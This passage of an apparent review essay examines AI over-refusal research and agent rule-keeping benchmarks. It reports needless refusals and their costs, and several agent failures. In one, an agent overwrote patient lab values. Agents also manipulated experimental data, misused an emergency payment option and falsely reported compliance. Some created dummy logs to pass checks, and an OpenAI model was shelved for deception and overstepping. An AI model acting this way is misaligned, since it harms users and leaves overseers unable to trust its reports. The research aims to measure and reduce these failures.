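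They also plotted Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal representations of the prompts. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes formed distinct groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. This is weaker evidence than the gradients because the plot compresses thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in it may still be separate in the model.

Their training method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts and removes those directions from the updates for harmless lookalikes. It also adds a training term that pushes the representations of the two groups apart. The researchers trained three models on 500 prompts, of which 200 were harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 harmless lookalikes. They compared GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the same kinds, using GPT-5.1 as the judge.

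| Model | Training | XSTest prompts answered | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety score on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 80% | 26% | 99.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 90% | 66% | 97.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | GOAL | 95% | 77% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Original | 75% | 20% | 99.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary | 90% | 59% | 99.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | GOAL | 93% | 73% | 99.8% |
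| Gemma-7B | Original | 70% | 62% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary | 81% | 58% | 97.7% |
| Gemma-7B | GOAL | 92% | 70% | 98.8% |

Llama-2-13B went from answering 20% of the hard OR-Bench prompts to answering 73%, with no loss of safety on this measure. Most of its earlier refusals on these prompts were therefore errors and did not provide a safety margin. The smaller Llama model lost about one point of safety, so a little of its caution may have been useful.

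Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in the Llama models. The 100 lookalikes also came from XSTest, OR-Bench and a similar collection, which makes new prompts from those sources easier than unfamiliar ones. But the gains carried over to two collections that the researchers had not used in training. The share of prompts that Llama-2-13B answered rose from 72% to 97% on one and from 68% to 89% on the other.

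The results are better evidence for the method than for the explanation. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful prompts unchanged, so it doesn't remove the pull toward refusal that the explanation relies on. Removing the ten directions did, by itself, raise the smaller Llama model's result on hard OR-Bench prompts from 66% to 72%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may refuse harmless requests for other reasons.

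### Harmful and harmless requests in pairs

López-Ávila and colleagues studied the boundary between refusing and answering within a single topic. For example, a tutoring service might want its model to refuse requests for political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 harmful political prompts paired with refusals.

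| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general tests of harm | 26.3% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The last result shows that the model had started to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous. Without it, the first two results would look like a great success, since training on politics also made the model safer on other topics.

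ThinkSafe, an earlier method, trained the same model on harmful prompts of many kinds. It reported unsafe answers of 5.6% on average over the same three tests, and refusals of only 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different prompts and settings, but it suggests that training can remove most harmful answers without increasing over-refusal, and that over-refusal rises sharply only when training removes the last few points. Going from ThinkSafe's result to the stricter one prevents about 5.5 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and adds about 73 needless refusals per 100 harmless ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 13 times as bad as a needless refusal. If harmless requests are 100 times as common, a harmful answer has to be more than 1,300 times as bad.

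To test the boundary more precisely, the researchers turned harmful prompts into pairs. Each pair has a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a harmless request on the same subject, which it should answer. They kept 1,539 pairs for testing and added about 5,000 harmless requests, made in the same way from other prompts, to the training data. The model then refused 4.2% of the harmless test prompts, down from 32.9%, and 87.7% of the harmful ones, down from 91.9%.

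For every 100 pairs, the added data prevented about 29 needless refusals and allowed about four more harmful answers. When harmless and harmful requests are equally common, this is an improvement only if a harmful answer is less than about seven times as bad as a needless refusal. A designer who considers a harmful answer 49 times as bad should accept the change only if harmless requests near this boundary outnumber harmful ones by more than seven to one. That may well be true for a tutoring service, but the designer would need usage data to know.

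Over-refusal also depended on which model had written the training answers to harmless prompts, a detail that had little to do with caution. In some training mixtures, a model other than Qwen3-8B had written them. When the researchers replaced these with Qwen3-8B's own answers, after checking that they were not refusals, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Unsafe answers rose modestly.

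The evidence covers one topic and mostly one model, and automated judges labeled which responses were refusals. Still, a designer who tests only one side of the boundary can easily mistake a changed threshold for better judgment.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI training method that scores the safety of the model's answer. OpenAI's earlier training had taught models to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse. In one example, two requests were for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The older model o3 answered one in full and refused the other because only the second sounded suspicious, even though the answer would have been just as useful to a malicious user in both cases.

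With safe-completions, the model has three options. It can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. Training multiplies two scores between 0 and 1,

reward = helpfulness × safety,

so a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can also score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and offers something useful.

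The middle option changes the refusal threshold. Suppose again that b = 49a. Suppose also that a general answer loses 30% of a full answer's value when the request is harmless, and does 5% of a full answer's harm when the request is harmful.

| Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6% | Full answer |
| 0.6% to 22% | General answer |
| Above 22% | Refusal |

At a probability of 2%, refusing and answering fully both have an expected loss of 0.98a, while the general answer has a loss of 0.34a. Two thresholds now replace the single one at 2%, and the model refuses only requests that are much more likely to be harmful. If the general answer did 50% of the harm instead of 5%, it would hardly ever be the best choice. The method therefore depends on removing most of the danger from an answer while keeping much of its value.

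Safe-completions move the main boundary from the request to the answer. OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior sets it at "meaningful facilitation", so an answer must not make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work, for example, may get a broad overview of well-known methods. The request still matters, since the model should refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information itself is harmless.

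The new boundary is more like a constraint than the old one was. Yuan and colleagues aim to maximize helpfulness within the safety policy, and more detail usually makes an answer more helpful. The best answer is then as detailed as the policy allows, which leaves no slack. Because the reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, it can even favor a slight violation. Suppose a general answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a more detailed one scores 0.8 for both because it breaks the policy mildly. The first earns 0.60 and the second 0.64. A designer can prevent this by making the safety score fall more steeply at the boundary, or build in a margin by making it fall before the boundary.

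The researchers compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training, while the other two, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
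| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI also had a model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's.

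The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the new training caused slightly more policy violations on plainly malicious requests about illicit behavior, though Yuan and colleagues think most of the extra violations were minor. Both findings fit a model that works close to the boundary, where errors are small. A few more violations may be acceptable if each does much less harm, but a count of violations doesn't measure their severity.

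The automated helpfulness scores exaggerate the gain on malicious requests. On their scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal scores 1 by definition, while safety advice scores 2 even if it doesn't help with the request. The human comparisons are better evidence. The controlled pair also shows that safe-completions improved helpfulness without reducing overall safety, so at least part of the loss of helpfulness under the older training did not improve safety.

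A designer can also make refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. A better refusal lowers a, the loss from refusing a harmless request. If a falls by half and b stays the same, the threshold falls from 2% to about 1%, so more caution is justified.

### Agents with a target and a rule

Agents often face less uncertainty, because the rule is written down. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* tests whether agents keep such rules when breaking them would improve a performance figure. Li, Fung and colleagues first published the benchmark in December 2025 and later extended it to models available by spring 2026.

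It has 40 scenarios, each in a simulated computer system with files and scripts. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that accepts only those with a laboratory value of 10.0 or less. The user wants at least 50 invitations, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. The other 25 have a value of 10.5. One model treated the 10.5 values as data entry errors, without any evidence, and overwrote all 25 records with lower values.

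Each scenario has one version in which the user demands the result outright and another in which the user only makes clear that a good result is important. Four language models read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. The table shows five of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Violations when the result was important | Violations when the user demanded it |
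|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56% | 69% |

Across all models, agents broke a rule in about 29% of the scenarios with the softer wording and 34% with the explicit demand, so the demand explains little of the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 40 scenarios, which shows that a model can respect the rules under this pressure, although with so few scenarios its true failure rate could still be as high as 9%.

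When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, the models rated 83% of their violations as unethical. The models could therefore recognize most of the violations when asked, but they still committed them during the task. This makes most of the violations different from a refusal triggered by the word "kill", which is a classification error.

Behavior also changed with the setting. In two scenarios, agents had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold. They manipulated the data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission but misbehaved in only 5% when preparing a grant renewal. Several model families improved with newer versions, but the violation rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will behave, or of how the same model will behave on a different task.

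The scenarios are artificial, and no human checked the judges' scores. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and warn against treating its rates as estimates of how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

### Persistence

Companies want agents that keep working without supervision, so their instructions often tell an agent not to stop until the task is done. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such instructions affect rule-keeping. In its 97 workplace scenarios, an agent can fully complete its task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to waive. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has one. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, so the agent has to leave the task unfinished and report back.

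The researchers put the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. In the persistent condition, they told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows average violation rates for 12 open models.

| Location of the rule | Ordinary run | Persistent run |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
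| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. In ordinary runs, six models broke the documents' rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six did so in at most about 6%. Persistence raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 65% to 90%, while GLM 5.3's stayed at 1%.

Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98% of the persistent runs that violated a document's rule, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample of violations that occurred only with persistence, the agent had written the rule down 89% of the time. Agents most often broke rules by using an emergency option meant for other situations. In the payment example, one model noted that the option was for payments the bank had returned, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. Across the whole sample, about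 a third of the final reports falsely claimed compliance, and only 38% disclosed the violation.

A margin would do little against these violations. Requiring a third signature does not help if the agent releases the payment without the second. A margin protects against an agent that respects the limit but misjudges where it is, and these agents mostly knew where it was. Moving the rule into the instruction made a much larger difference, although no instruction can include all of an organization's rules. The organization can also remove the agent's access to the emergency option, so that compliance does not depend on the agent's choice.

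Lee and colleagues tested only open models and ran them in a single software framework. They also instructed their agents to be persistent, and models trained to be persistent may behave differently.

### A model that did too much

A model's willingness to go beyond its task has already affected a major release. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal testing, and OpenAI confirmed the decision (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what the user had asked without checking back.

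These accounts include no violation rates, so the model cannot be compared with those in the benchmarks. However, a developer considered such behavior serious enough to give up a planned release.

An agent can go beyond its task without breaking any written rule. It must again decide under uncertainty, this time about whether the user would object, but it can also ask. If c is the burden of a question on the user and b is the harm from an unwanted action, the agent should ask when the probability of an objection is above c/b, assuming that the answer settles the matter. Suppose a question is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, and an unwanted action is still 49 times as bad as such a refusal. The agent should then ask whenever the probability is above about 0.2%, whereas if it could not ask, it should refuse only above 2%. An agent may therefore ask far too rarely even if users would have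 approved most of its actions.

### Just inside the rule

The boundary theorem predicts that an agent that respects a limit will still use all the room it permits whenever doing so increases its reward. Neither benchmark measures how much of that room an agent uses. Unfinished-Bench records only whether the agent changed something it had to leave alone, and Li and colleagues' scale distinguishes careless runs from deliberate violations. Lee and colleagues also describe related tests, such as ScopeBench, in which security-testing agents can reach their goal only by leaving their authorized scope. By that description, ScopeBench also tests whether agents exceed their limits.

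Many rules are either kept or broken, and there is no useful sense in which an agent can come close to breaking them. A rule that payments need a second signature is one example. Distance from the limit matters when a rule sets an amount, such as a spending limit, a maximum dose or a maximum number of messages per customer. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF measured how close a chatbot's average harm score came to a numerical limit, but we can infer little from such a score about how an agent treats a rule at work.

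The closest evidence concerns agents that satisfied the wording of a check but defeated its purpose. In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a script tests only whether a safety log exists, not whether its contents are genuine, and some agents created dummy files to pass checks like this one. The judges rightly counted this as a violation. It shows that some agents look for the weakest reading of a rule, but not how they behave when the rule is clear and they intend to keep it.

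A simple experiment could measure that. Suppose a customer service agent may give refunds of up to $100 without approval, and the company rewards it for customer satisfaction. A researcher could give it complaints that justify refunds of about $60, then repeat the test with a limit of $80. An agent that pays about $60 both times is judging the complaints, while one that pays $99 and then $79 is treating the limit as a target. Both would pass a test that checks only for violations. The company could control the second agent's spending by lowering the limit, just as the employer can with the courier. An $80 limit wouldn't affect the first agent until a complaint justified a larger refund, and then the customer would receive too little.
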